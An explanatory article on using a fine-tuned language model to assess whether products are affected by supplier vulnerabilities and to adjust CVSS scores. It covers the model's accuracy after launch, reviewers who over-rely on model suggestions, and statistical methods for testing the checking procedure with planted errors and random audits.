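Few organisations have published results from using a language model for this kind of work. *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case, a system that the medical-device maker Siemens Healthineers built for its own products. When a supplier announces a flaw in a component, the system judges whether each product that contains the component is affected, explains why, and adjusts the CVSS metrics to that product. This is a slightly different task from giving a base score.

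The company trained a small open model, MPT-7B, on its experts' past assessments. Fixed rules then correct obvious mistakes. For example, if the model classifies a product as unaffected, the system produces no vector, and if the product is affected, a rule makes sure the vector has the right format. Experts validate the results, starting with products marked as affected, and their corrections become training data for the next version.

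On 10,000 assessments made after launch, the model's decision on whether a product was affected matched the experts' 86% of the time, down from 94% in the test before launch. The model scored 0.98 out of 1 on the adjusted metrics, but the researchers note that it scored low on rare values. It also made up details, such as software versions, in its written comments. A team that tests a tool only on old cases will probably miss problems like these.

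Subscores need checking too. In one example from the training data, an expert comments that a flaw in an Intel driver was under control partly because "Exploitability score (0.8) is below threshold". If a model had written 2.8 instead, the expert's reasoning would have been wrong even if the base score in the answer had stayed the same.

Checking every assessment by hand would take more than 500 full-time staff. The company estimates that it needs 1.7 million assessments a month, and each takes an expert 194 seconds on average, which comes to about 92,000 hours a month. Ghosh and colleagues don't report what share of the results experts validate, but it seems unlikely to be all of them.

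### Reviewers who trust the tool too much

A person's approval is a weak check if the person mostly accepts what the tool suggests. At Siemens Healthineers, experts can fill in the assessment form automatically with the model's answers and then revise them, which saves time but makes agreement the easiest choice. Some of the high agreement on metrics may come from experts accepting suggestions they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The experts disagreed with about 14% of the decisions on whether a product was affected, so they didn't accept everything. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure over-reliance, so its effect could be large or negligible.

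The most direct evidence on CVSS comes from the keyword-highlighting tool, which could raise people's confidence without consistently improving their accuracy. A tool that suggests a finished score might influence people more, but this is untested.

A team can measure how much the model's suggestions influence its own reviewers by giving two groups the same flaws to score and showing only one group the model's vectors, some of which contain a deliberate mistake. Suppose reviewers choose a particular wrong value in 40% of cases when the model suggests it, and in 10% when they see no suggestion. The suggestion then accounts for 30 percentage points. If the gap is that large, reviewers should choose their own values before seeing the model's.

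Review times are another useful signal. Half of the Siemens Healthineers assessments took an expert 58 seconds or less, but some took much longer, which raised the average to 194 seconds. A reviewer who approves every vector within five seconds probably isn't reading the descriptions.

### Measuring the procedure

The same method can test the whole procedure. The team takes 100 correct answers and 100 with planted errors, runs them all through the checks, and counts the errors it misses and the correct answers it flags. The planted errors should be realistic:

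- a CNA's score attributed to NVD
- a v2 subscore in a v3.1 answer
- an old score that NVD has since changed
- a score that is 0.1 too low because of ordinary rounding
- a vector with one wrong metric and a score that matches it

Suppose the procedure misses 6 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 4 of the 100 correct answers. What this means in practice depends on how often real answers are wrong:

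| Per 1,000 real answers | If 10% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 94 | 9 |
| Wrong answers missed | 6 | 1 |
| Correct answers flagged | 36 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 28% | 81% |

If most flags are false alarms, reviewers may start to ignore them. That is a good reason to use exact look-ups wherever possible, because a correct look-up almost never flags a correct answer.

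The team should also count the misses separately for each type of error. If the checks catch all 20 examples of one type, the true miss rate for that type could still be up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to below 5% requires about 60 examples without a miss.

Planted errors can test only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To find the others, the team should regularly audit a random sample of the scores that passed every check. If 1% of these scores were wrong, the chance of finding no error in a sample of 300 would be:

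```
0.99^300 = 0.049
```

If 1% of the scores were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors just under 5% of the time. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the true error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. One error in the sample raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. A clean sample of 30 shows only that the rate is probably below 10%.

These limits hold only if the sample is random and the auditor can recognise an error. For a published score, the auditor repeats the look-up by hand, using the stored date to separate a real mistake from a later revision. A score that the model estimated has no correct answer to compare it with. Two people can score the flaw independently without seeing the model's vector, but since experts often disagree, the result measures agreement rather than accuracy. The team should audit published scores and estimates separately,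 because a good result for the look-ups could hide a poor one for the estimates.
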